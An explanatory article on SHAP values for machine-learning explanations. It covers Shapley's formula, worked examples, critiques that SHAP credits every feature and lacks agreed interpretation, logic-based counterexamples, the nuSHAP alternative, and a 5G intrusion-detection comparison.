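# Two weaknesses of SHAP values as explanations: every feature gets a score, and there is no agreed way to read the scores

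## What SHAP computes and what the two complaints say

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine learning model. The model takes a row of inputs, called features, and returns a number, such as a price or a probability of disease. SHAP assigns each feature in the row a number, called its SHAP value. The SHAP values add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.

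Suppose a model prices an apartment at €300,000, and its average prediction is €310,000. A SHAP-style explanation might attribute €30,000 to the nearby park, €10,000 to the floor area, nothing to the second-floor location and minus €50,000 to a ban on cats. These four numbers sum to minus €10,000, the difference between this prediction and the average. The example comes from *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (Molnar, 2023).

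SHAP is based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, in cooperative game theory, for fairly dividing a sum among the people who earned it together. In 2010, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko proposed using it to explain the predictions of any model, and in 2014 they developed the computation further. Few people took it up, and Molnar suspects this was partly because estimation was slow and there was no published code. Then Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the method SHAP and showed that six existing techniques shared one underlying form. An open-source Python package called shap helped it spread, as did a fast algorithm for tree-based models in 2020.

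SHAP is now a standard tool in regulated industries. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those using AI used some explainability method. Shapley additive explanations, at 64%, were second only to general feature rankings, at 72%. The number of users has probably grown since. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents to the October 2026 survey used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the two surveys had different respondents.

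### How a prediction becomes a game

Molnar introduces Shapley's rule with a shared taxi. Alice, Bob and Charlie ride home together for $51. Alone, Alice would pay $15, Bob $25 because he insists on a luxury car, and Charlie $38. Alice and Bob live together, so a ride for the two of them costs $25. Alice and Charlie would pay $41, and Bob and Charlie $51. Each person's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the fare across the six possible orders in which the three can get in. Alice adds $15 in the two orders where she is first, nothing when only Bob is already inside, $3 when only Charlie is, and nothing in the two orders where she is last, so her Shapley value is $5.50. Bob's is $15.50 and Charlie's is $30, and the three values add up to $51.

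In SHAP, the features take the place of the passengers, and a value function replaces the fare table. For any set of features, the value function gives the output the model is taken to produce when only those features are known. Unlike a taxi firm, which can quote a fare for two people, a model trained on four features cannot run on two. SHAP therefore fills in the missing inputs with values drawn from background data, a collection of reference cases such as the training set or a sample of it.

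There are two main ways to estimate a model's output when only some features are known. The marginal value function fills in the unknown features with values from the background data, regardless of the known ones, then averages the model's outputs. It may therefore combine one person's weight with the body mass index of somebody half as heavy. The conditional value function uses only values that fit the known ones, so a heavy person gets a plausible body mass index. But analysts must first estimate which values go together, and that is hard to do well.

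Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. They then offered a shortcut: assume that the features are independent, which turns the calculation into the marginal version. The two versions agree exactly when the features are independent, but can divide the credit quite differently when they are not.

Write n for the number of features and v(S) for the value of a set S. The SHAP value of feature i is then

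φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the amount by which the value changes when i joins S. The first bracket is the proportion of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write out the case of three features. The weights are 1/3 for joining an empty set, 1/6 for joining each of the other two features alone, and 1/3 for joining both. Those are Alice's weights in the taxi. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so for most real models the software estimates the scores by sampling, or uses a shortcut that fits the type of model.

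Why this average and no other? Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties:

- The scores add up to the total, here the prediction minus the average prediction (the sum rule, or efficiency).
- Two features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores (symmetry).
- A feature that contributes nothing to any set gets zero (the null player rule).
- If a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, a feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two (additivity).

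Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different list of properties. The most distinctive is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score must not fall.

### Two models worked by hand

Take the linear model f = 3a + b + 0.05c. Each feature averages 0 in the background data, and the case to explain is a = b = c = 1. The prediction is 4.05 and the average prediction is 0, so SHAP distributes 4.05 points among the three features.

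Under the marginal value function, learning that a = 1 changes a's contribution to the output from its average of 0 to 3. The change is the same whichever other features are already known, so a's score, which is the average of these changes, is also 3. The same reasoning gives b a score of 1 and c a score of 0.05. Lundberg and Lee's general rule for linear models is that a feature's score equals its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

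The four properties give the same result without any averaging. Additivity lets us treat 3a, b and 0.05c as three separate models. Only c matters in the third, so a and b get zero there under the null player rule, and c gets the whole 0.05 under the sum rule. A trivial feature gets a score because the properties don't allow its contribution to be assigned to any other feature.

The second model has no separable parts. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let f = a AND b, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The case to explain is a = b = 1. When neither feature is known, the average output is 1/4. When one feature is known to be 1, the output depends on the other coin and averages 1/2. When both are known to be 1, the output is 1.

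| Order of joining | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| b, then a | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The SHAP values sum to 3/4, the prediction of 1 minus the average of 1/4. Neither feature produces the output alone, and most of the credit belongs to the pair. Because the two features are symmetric, SHAP splits the credit equally between them.

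The even split depends on the coins being alike. If a were 1 in 90% of the background cases and b still in half of them, a would score only 0.075 and b 0.475 for the same model and case. Learning that a is 1 changes the expected output little, because a is usually 1. SHAP values measure departures from the background data, so in a linear model even a feature with a large coefficient scores zero when its value equals the background mean.

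### The first complaint: every feature gets a score

*Shapley Values*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, states the first complaint bluntly. It calls the Shapley value "the wrong explanation method if you seek sparse explanations", meaning ones with few features. Shapley explanations use all the features, while people prefer selective explanations. The chapter suggests that laypersons might be better served by LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction and can use only a few features.

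SHAP gives every feature a score, but the scores can differ widely. In the linear example they are 3, 1 and 0.05. Feature a scores sixty times as much as c, and a reader can easily see that a mattered most.

SHAP does not define a threshold below which a score is negligible. No fixed threshold could work for every model, because the scores are in the units of the model's output. Multiplying that output by 100 turns a score of 0.05 into 5 without changing the model in any way that matters. A threshold relative to the largest score has a different problem, because many small scores can add up to a large one. If a model had a hundred features like c, their scores would total 5, more than those of a and b combined, and a rule that dropped each one as trivial would drop over half of the explanation.

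The other part of the complaint is that the SHAP formula treats every input equally, as a player. It gives users no way to specify that one feature causes another, or that one is a real candidate for explaining the output and another is an irrelevant column left in the data. Some variants of SHAP accept causal knowledge, but Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that these require a causal graph, a map of which features influence which, and that nobody has one in the vast majority of applications.

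Critics sometimes describe the surplus features as irrelevant, but whether a feature the model never uses can get a nonzero score depends on the value function. Under the marginal version, such a feature always gets exactly zero. For example, a fourth input d added to the linear model with a coefficient of 0 would score 0 in every case. Under the conditional version, d can get a nonzero score if it is correlated with a, because knowing d then gives information about a. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional SHAP values still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. The null player rule holds in both versions, but it applies to the value function and not to the model's formula.

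The criticism that SHAP credits unused features is false for marginal values but can be true for conditional ones. The criticism that it credits trivial features is true for both. Checking whether a score is zero is also a less useful way to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones than it looks. A flexible model trained on real data may make slight use of a column of pure noise, which then gets a small score. A more serious problem is that in some models a decisive feature scores zero.

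Defenders can fairly answer that the sum rule is meant to make the explanation complete. Without c, the scores in the linear explanation add up to 4, not 4.05. *Shapley Values* itself lists distributing the full prediction among the features as a strength of the method, and LIME does not guarantee this. Whether a complete account is useful depends on who asked for the explanation, and an auditor and a borrower who was refused a loan probably want different things.

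### From single predictions to a whole model

To find out which features matter to a model in general, people usually compute SHAP values for many cases and take each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. Averaging the signed values instead would give every feature in the linear example a score of zero over the background data, because cases above the feature's mean cancel those below it.

The resulting ranking depends on how the scores are summarised. SHAP's *scatter plot* documentation uses a demonstration model that predicts from census data whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. Age ranks first by mean absolute SHAP value, but capital gain ranks first by the maximum or the 95th percentile. Averaging favours features that have some effect on nearly everyone's prediction over those that have a very large effect on only a few.

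Two charts show most of this information. The summary plot, documented on SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, has a row for each feature, with a dot for each case. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. Rows are sorted by mean absolute SHAP value, largest first, and the software shows ten features by default.

The dependence plot shows a single feature's values on the horizontal axis and its SHAP values on the vertical axis. For the linear model, a's plot is a straight line with a slope of 3. Vertical spread indicates an interaction, meaning that the same feature value has different effects in different cases. In the AND model, a and b interact, so when a is 1, its score is 3/8 if b is also 1, but 1/8 if b is 0.

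### The second complaint: no agreed way to read the scores

SHAP produces a list of numbers, or a chart of many lists, but no instructions for turning them into a finding. In *CLE-SH*, a paper on biomedical uses of SHAP, Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) write that "there is still no consensus on which information to prioritize". They also see no clear agreement on how to extract statistically valid results. Molnar's guide lists, as one of SHAP's limitations, the lack of consensus on what an attribution should look like.

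The lack of an agreed way to read SHAP scores extends to how many features to report. Kim and colleagues object that researchers pick round numbers such as 10, 15 or 20 without justifying them. The summary plot's default of ten is a display setting that isn't based on any property of Shapley values.

The analyst also chooses which data to compare a prediction against. *Shapley Values* explains why a model gave one penguin a low probability of being female. Compared with all the penguins in the data, its bill length pushed most strongly towards female, while most other features pointed to male. When it was compared only with other penguins of the same species, the main reason for the low probability was body weight. Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which comparison the analyst used. The chapter sensibly advises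 choosing a meaningful reference dataset, but the analyst still has to decide which one to use.

A SHAP value is neither a slope nor the amount by which the prediction would change if somebody removed the feature and retrained the model. For example, if f = −2d and d averages 5, the SHAP value of d in a case with d = 3 is −2 × (3 − 5) = +4, yet raising d would lower the prediction. A loan applicant with a positive score for income therefore cannot conclude that earning €300 more a year would improve the result by a given amount. For such questions, the chapter recommends setting the scores beside a plot that varies one feature and holds the others fixed.

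Herren and colleagues summarise a debate in which some critics find Shapley values an awkward fit for explaining models, and others observe that many professional data scientists misinterpret them. They also report the defence that the general approach is sound, but users must work out which variety of Shapley value suits their problem. Chen and colleagues make this case in more detail for the two value functions. In their view, the marginal version describes how the model's formula works, the conditional version describes what information its predictions depend on, and any method that scores correlated features faces the same choice. This is a good answer to the charge that SHAP is incoherent, but a weaker one to the second complaint, because it assumes that users know they are making a choice and tell their readers which one they made.

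## A model whose decisive feature gets a SHAP value of zero

A feature with a SHAP score of zero can still matter, because the null player rule does not hold in reverse. Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé, three computer scientists who work on logic-based explanations, have published small models that show this. In these models, one feature settles the output by itself but scores zero, while another gets a nonzero score even though it could take any value without changing the output. They argue that SHAP scores can therefore mislead people who base decisions on them, and they have built a replacement.

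### Two features and four averages

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), a survey of the dispute, contains the smallest of these models. The model has two features, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1. If x1 is 1, the output is 1. If x1 is 0, the output is 3/2 when x2 is 1 and −1/2 when x2 is 0. The case to explain is x1 = x2 = 1, where the output is 1.

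All four combinations of inputs are equally likely. The features are therefore independent, and the marginal and conditional value functions agree. The expected outputs are:

- 3/4 when neither feature is known, the average of 1, 1, 3/2 and −1/2
- 1 when only x1 is known
- 5/4 when only x2 is known, the average of 1 and 3/2
- 1 when both are known

| Order of joining | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
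|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

The scores add up to 1/4, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average of 3/4, and x2 gets all of it. Yet x1 being 1 is enough to determine the output, and switching x2 from 1 to 0 would not change it.

Changing the model's outputs can make the wrongly credited feature's score arbitrarily large. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, replace the outputs 3/2 and −1/2 with 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α, for any nonzero α. Then x1 always scores 0 and x2 scores α. If α is 100, x2 scores 100 for a prediction of 1.

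### Logical relevance

The critics judge these scores against a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal, and is called an abductive explanation, if removing any one of its features would lose the guarantee. A feature is logically relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

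In the example, {x1} is sufficient. The set {x2} is not, because the output would be 3/2 if x1 were 0. The pair {x1, x2} is sufficient but not minimal, because x2 can be removed. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x1}, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant.

Many predictions have more than one minimal sufficient set. In the AND model, if a and b are both 1, the only minimal sufficient set is {a, b}. If both are 0, either feature alone guarantees the output of 0, so {a} and {b} are separate minimal sets and both features are relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call irrelevance "a fairly demanding condition", because a feature has to be missing from every minimal set. They also describe an irrelevant feature as one that appears in no if-then rule that fits the case, yields the prediction and has no unnecessary conditions.

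When a model outputs a number, the definition also needs a tolerance, usually written δ. Two outputs count as the same prediction if they differ by no more than δ. The result above for the two-feature model holds for any δ below 1/2.

### Why the zero breaks no rule

Learning x1 first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, while learning it after x2 lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. Each order of joining has a weight of 1/2, so the score of x1 is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0. The null player rule covers only features that never make a difference, so it does not apply to x1.

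The rule doesn't require a zero for x2 either. When x1 is 0, x2 decides whether the output is 3/2 or −1/2, so someone who knows neither feature should expect a higher output on learning that x2 is 1. The scores satisfy all four properties of the Shapley value.

Working out the scores for the other three inputs shows more clearly what is at stake:

| x1 | x2 | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
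| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/4 |

Whenever x1 is 1, the output is 1, regardless of x2. But the score of x1 is then 0 if x2 is 1, and 1/2 if x2 is 0. This dependence on x2 is hard to justify if the score is meant to explain why the output is 1. It makes sense if the score is meant to explain why the output differs from what was expected. If we know only that x2 is 0, we expect an output of 1/4, and learning that x1 is 1 raises that to 1.

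A dependence plot of the SHAP values in the table would show the cases with x1 = 1 at two heights, 0 and 1/2. This spread would keep an analyst from concluding that x1 had no effect, though someone who saw only one prediction's explanation might still make that mistake.

The score of exactly zero is sensitive to the choice of background cases. If x2 were 1 in 40% of them and x1 were still 1 in half, x1 would score 0.05. But x2 would score 0.30, so the ranking would still be wrong by the critics' standard. If x1 stays at 50%, its score exceeds x2's in absolute value only when x2 is 1 in more than three quarters of the background cases.

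The disagreement is therefore about what an explanation should show. Logical relevance identifies the features that guarantee this output, while SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average among the features. Neither is a mistaken version of the other. The critics have a stronger case against the way people read the scores. According to a 2024 paper by Létoffé and colleagues, the idea that a score of zero indicates no contribution goes back to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 article. The two-feature model is a counterexample to that idea, and anyone who uses SHAP to decide which inputs they can safely ignore is relying on it.

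### Are the examples too artificial?

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that several kinds of misleading scores can arise in yes-or-no functions with any number of features above two or three. Such proofs are part of the critics' answer to the objection that it is always possible to construct a peculiar function. They show that the problem isn't limited to tiny models, but they don't show how often it occurs in models that people use.

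In a companion paper, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) used examples closer to practice. They took two decision trees from other researchers' publications and calculated exact Shapley values for every possible input. In a tree that diagnoses a disease, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases, or 19.7%. In a tree that judges ripeness, this happened in 82 of 486, or about 17%. They also built five decision diagrams, which are compact relatives of decision trees, from public datasets, and found rates from 11.5% to 33.3%.

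These rates are high, but the test counts a case whenever at least one irrelevant feature scores higher than a relevant one, even if the top of the ranking is right. The calculation also treats every combination of inputs as equally likely, although some combinations are more common than others in real patients.

One case from the diagnostic tree shows such a reversal. The patient is over five years old, lives in a rural area, is not vomiting and has no petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin). The tree predicts the disease. Age and area together guarantee this prediction, and so do age and the absence of vomiting. Petechiae are in neither set and are irrelevant to the prediction. Yet their absence gets a SHAP value of −0.143, which is larger in size than the 0.045 for the absence of vomiting. Age has the highest value, 0.357.

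The −0.143 would be useful to a doctor who wants to know what counted against the diagnosis, because the absence of spots lowered the output. But the tree would predict the disease with or without spots, so the value would mislead a doctor who wants to know whether finding spots would change the diagnosis.

Huang and Marques-Silva also report two patients for whom the area had a SHAP score of exactly 0 in the same tree, although it was relevant. Unlike the feature that scored zero in the two-feature model, the area was hardly decisive in these cases. Petechiae alone guaranteed the prediction, and they also had the highest SHAP score, 0.137.

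Another objection is that several early examples were classifiers whose classes carried numbers such as 0, 1, 4 and 7, and averaging class labels is questionable. Létoffé and colleagues responded in 2024 with regression models, whose outputs are real quantities. In one of them, both features can take any value from −1/2 to 3/2. The output equals x1 whenever x1 is at least 1/2. Below that, the output is x2 + 1 if x2 is at least 1/2, and x2 − 2 otherwise. When x1 = x2 = 1, the four expected outputs are 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 1, so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1/2.

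The output of that model jumps at x1 = 1/2, whereas many real models are continuous. The same paper therefore gives a continuous model with the same fault. This model is also Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. Researchers value this property because it limits how far a small disturbance can shift a prediction. The paper also sketches how to smooth the model's creases with polynomials, so that the function can be differentiated as many times as desired.

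These extensions show that a model can be continuous, or even smooth, and still get misleading scores. However, the functions had to be chosen so that the contributions of x1 cancelled, so the results show that such models exist but not that they are common.

Defenders of SHAP can also reject the definition of relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that researchers in logic have studied it since the 1990s, so it was not invented to make SHAP look bad. They also argue from adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change a model's prediction. If an adversarial example changes an irrelevant feature, some of its other changes are enough to alter the prediction without that one. In the two-feature model, changing x1 alone moves the output from 1 to 3/2, while changing x2 alone has no effect.

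Adversarial examples are a good reason to care about logical relevance when someone might tamper with the inputs. They are a weaker reason to discard SHAP, because they also concern what could change a given prediction. They support the critics' choice of question but don't show that SHAP is bad at measuring what it is meant to measure.

The most practical defence of SHAP is its record. In a 2025 doctoral thesis quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, Zezhen He acknowledges SHAP's limitations but points to its effectiveness and its contribution to discoveries in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions in papers that build on SHAP. They also reject relying on experts to check the results, because such checks are prone to error for complex models. They are right that citations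 don't prove that a method is sound, though their counterexamples don't show that any particular published conclusion is wrong.

### Molnar's case for imperfect methods

Molnar offers a broader defence in the essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He argues against "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use an explanation method until researchers have defined exactly what it measures. He accepts many of the criticisms as guidance for research. But he argues that in applied work somebody has to interpret the model anyway, and that a method should be judged by whether it does more good than harm.

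Molnar argues that a scenario in which a method misleads people does not settle whether they should use it. He once got an electric shock from touching a toaster's heating element with a spoon, and he still thinks toasters are worth having. He concedes that the method's net benefit is hard to measure, because that would take a representative sample of real applications and a way to score their success. He relies instead on his experience that different interpretation methods usually give a coherent picture of the same model.

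He also argues mathematically that SHAP values are closely tied to what linear and additive models do. The values reproduce the slopes of a linear model. An additive model passes each feature through its own curve and sums the results, and each feature's SHAP values follow its curve.

The two-feature model is not a sum of separate effects, because x2 matters only when x1 is 0. Molnar himself says that interpretation becomes trickier when features interact. His examples are compatible with the critics' examples, because SHAP scores are easy to interpret in models without interactions but can mislead in models with strong ones. People often choose complex models because they capture interactions.

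His test of net benefit is sensible, but it doesn't settle who has the burden of proof. An occasional odd score does little harm to an analyst who is exploring a model and can look at several charts, but it could do a lot of harm to someone who uses a single list of scores to rule out causes of an equipment failure.

### nuSHAP: the same formula with a different game

The critics blame the value function, not Shapley's formula, and their replacement, nuSHAP, changes only the value function. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) give a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise.

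The idea comes from the study of voting. In 1954 Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Under nuSHAP, a feature's score is the proportion of orders in which adding it turns an insufficient set of features into a sufficient one. In the two-feature model, x1 makes the set sufficient in both orders, so it scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

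The exact nuSHAP score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant, so a reader can infer irrelevance from a zero score, an inference that fails for SHAP. The scores also don't depend on the model's outputs in unrelated cases. Replacing 3/2 with 201 would not change them, as long as the outputs remained distinguishable from 1.

This can give a minor feature as much credit as a major one. Consider the linear model f = 3a + b + 0.05c at a = b = c = 1, where each feature can range from −1 to 1. SHAP scores the features 3, 1 and 0.05. If the output has to stay at exactly 4.05, only the full set of three features is sufficient, so nuSHAP gives each of them 1/3, even though it was meant to stop SHAP from crediting unimportant features.

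The choice of tolerance determines how many features appear in the explanation. If differences of up to 0.1 don't matter, c becomes irrelevant, and a and b score 1/2 each. If differences of up to 2.1 don't matter, a alone is sufficient and scores 1. A tolerance has an advantage over a cutoff for small SHAP scores, because people can often say what difference in a price or a dose would matter to them. For a classifier, it is even simpler to ask only whether the class stays the same. But somebody still has to choose a tolerance for every regression model, and the scores can depend heavily on it.

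nuSHAP also drops some information. Its scores are never negative and add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. A borrower who narrowly passes a credit check and one who passes easily are in the same class, and nuSHAP makes no use of the difference.

Checking sufficiency against every possible input takes too long for complex models, so nuSHAP checks it against a sample. A set of features fails the check if some sampled row matches the case on those features but has a different prediction. nuSHAP then estimates the scores using randomly chosen joining orders. In the experiments, Marques-Silva and colleagues set it to keep the error within 0.0015 with a probability of 98.5%.

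That margin covers the random choice of orders but not the quality of the sample. If no sampled row with a different prediction shares the case's value for some feature, that feature will count as sufficient by itself. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are accurate for the sample but may not match the model. The same qualification applies to their statement elsewhere in the paper that nuSHAP is "guaranteed" not to mislead.

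### How far the two rankings disagree

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, from the iris flower measurements, with four features, to the MNIST images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels. The models were logistic regressions, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers, boosted trees and a neural network. They explained 50 randomly chosen cases from each tabular dataset and 20 MNIST images. They gave nuSHAP the same sampled rows that SHAP had used.

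They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the first feature in each list, then the first two, and so on up to the first five. It weights the share of features in common at each step by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The table gives the average overlap when SHAP ranks features by the absolute value of their scores. The chance column gives the expected overlap between two random orderings, calculated with the same weights.

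| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap | Chance | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| corral | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| adult | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| connect-4 | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
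| clean1 | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| dna | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools. This is true of MNIST, where the highest overlap for any image was 0.06, but their figures don't support it in general. On the other ten datasets, the average overlap is above chance, and on iris it is close to the maximum.

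That maximum is lower than 1. With these weights, identical lists of five features would score 31/32, or about 0.97, and identical lists of four would score about 0.94. In the earlier report of the experiment, Marques-Silva and colleagues were surprised that the overlap never reaches 1, but the truncation at five ranks probably explains this. The highest values they list for mux6 and iris are 0.97 and 0.94, which appear to be perfect matches.

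Small differences at the top of the lists also lower the overlap sharply. Two lists that contain the same five features and differ only in the order of the first two have an overlap of 0.47. An average of 0.50 on corral could therefore reflect lists that differ mainly in which of two features comes first. Ranking SHAP's scores with their signs, so that strongly negative features go to the bottom, cuts the overlap on the dna dataset from 0.43 to 0.17.

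SHAP and nuSHAP tend to agree less as the number of features grows, and on several datasets they would often lead an analyst to different features. But disagreement doesn't show which tool is wrong. The paper treats nuSHAP's ranking as correct and counts every departure from it as an error by SHAP. A reader who wants to know what moved a prediction away from the average has no reason to accept that.

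The paper describes the run times as similar. nuSHAP was faster on six datasets, including all of those on which SHAP took more than a second, and slower on the other five. The comparison probably favors nuSHAP a little, because SHAP had already collected the sampled rows. The paper also compares nuSHAP only with general-purpose versions of SHAP, although a much faster version exists for trees.

### Sparse explanations of network attacks

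Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, tested a logical method on alerts about attacks on mobile networks. Short explanations would be valuable here because security staff need to know quickly what triggered an alert. The researchers trained boosted-tree models on three datasets of network attacks and explained 268 correct alerts. They computed SHAP values with the fast version for trees and produced the logical explanations with VoTE-XAI, a tool that starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. A feature stays out if the remaining ones still guarantee the alert. The features left at the end form one minimal sufficient set.

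| Dataset | All features | Positive SHAP scores per alert | One minimal sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD (floods and port scans) | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA (attacks on 4G and 5G signalling) | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP (attacks on a protocol in the 5G core) | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The logical explanations were shorter on every dataset and faster to compute, taking 0.001 to 0.002 seconds per alert compared with about 0.03 seconds for SHAP. This is the best evidence in the dispute that logic-based explanations can avoid listing too many features in a working system.

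The counts are not quite comparable, though. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani included every feature with a positive SHAP score to avoid choosing an arbitrary threshold. They left out negative scores because they wanted to know what had raised the alert. An analyst who reads only the five largest scores has a shorter list than most of the logical explanations, but those five features may not be enough to produce the alert.

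For two of the datasets, VoTE-XAI also found hundreds of minimal explanations per alert. The one an analyst sees depends on the order in which the tool tries to remove features. Two analysts with the same model and alert could therefore receive different short lists that are both correct.

This matters for the critics' wider argument because a feature is relevant if it appears in any minimal explanation, so there must be more relevant features than a single explanation contains. No minimal explanation can contain another, and nine features can form at most 126 sets that meet this condition, so two hundred or more minimal explanations must involve at least ten features. For the PFCP alerts, that is about twice the four to six features in one explanation. For the MSA dataset, even a single explanation contains 27 to 41 features, all of them relevant by definition. Létoffé and colleagues compared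 only the top five features because, they argued, people can grasp only a few. By that standard, the MSA explanations are too long as well.

Large models can have many relevant features because a sufficient set has to guarantee the output even in the worst case. For example, a detector might raise an alert when traffic is high unless a maintenance flag is on. Traffic is high in half of the background cases, and the flag is off in 999 out of 1,000. When traffic is high and the flag is off, the minimal sufficient set contains both features, because the flag could have been on. nuSHAP gives each feature 1/2. SHAP gives 0.49975 to the traffic and 0.00075 to the flag, since the flag is almost always off. A model with hundreds of such rare exceptions would have hundreds of relevant features, most of which would make almost no difference in ordinary cases.

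This may account for some of the disagreements in the 5G study. All of SHAP's top-ranked features also appeared in the logical explanations, but some features in the logical explanations were not among SHAP's top-ranked. In one type of port scan, the total number of bytes appeared in about 92% of the minimal explanations but had an average SHAP value of about zero. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani see such gaps as a weakness of SHAP. They note that some of the features SHAP ranked low, such as the timing of a connection's opening handshake, are known signs of attack, which is useful outside evidence for those features. Frequent appearance in minimal explanations is not enough evidence by itself, because a feature can be necessary for a guarantee and still have little effect on the model's output for typical traffic.

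Finding all the relevant features can also be slow. Listing every minimal explanation took up to 9 seconds per alert on 5G-NIDD and up to 1.8 seconds on PFCP. On the MSA dataset, which has 478 features, the full calculation took about 17 hours on average for a single class of attack, so the researchers imposed a one-hour limit. An operator can get one short, valid explanation almost immediately but may wait much longer to learn which features are irrelevant.

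## Duplicated, correlated and redundant features that share credit

In the two-feature model of the last section, x1 and x2 varied independently, so the marginal and conditional value functions agreed. Real features usually share information. A medical dataset may contain both weight and body mass index, and a credit file may record nearly the same income in two columns. SHAP divides credit among such features, and the two value functions divide it differently.

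### One feature and its exact copy

Take the model f = x1 and add a second input, x2, that always equals x1 but that the model ignores. Suppose both are 1 in half of the background cases and −1 in the other half, so their mean is 0. The case to explain is x1 = x2 = 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so SHAP has one point to distribute. The expected outputs are:

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
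|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x2 alone is known. The conditional version then uses only cases with x2 = 1, and x1 is 1 in all of them. The marginal version draws x1 from all cases, where it averages 0.

Under the conditional version, whichever feature joins first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/2. Under the marginal version, x1 adds 1 and x2 adds nothing in both orders, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the same model with values of 0 and 1, where the conditional scores are 1/4 each.

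The conditional scores are suitable for judging how much knowing each feature helps predict the output, and here knowing x2 helps as much as knowing x1. The marginal scores are suitable for judging which inputs the model uses, and this model uses only x1.

Other formulas make the same predictions on every real case, including f = x2, f = (x1 + x2)/2 and f = 3x1 − 2x2. The conditional scores are 1/2 and 1/2 for all of them. The marginal scores are 0 and 1 for the first, 1/2 and 1/2 for the second, and 3 and −2 for the third. An engineer debugging the model needs to know about these differences, but a scientist studying the data does not, because the choice among these formulas may be an accident of training.

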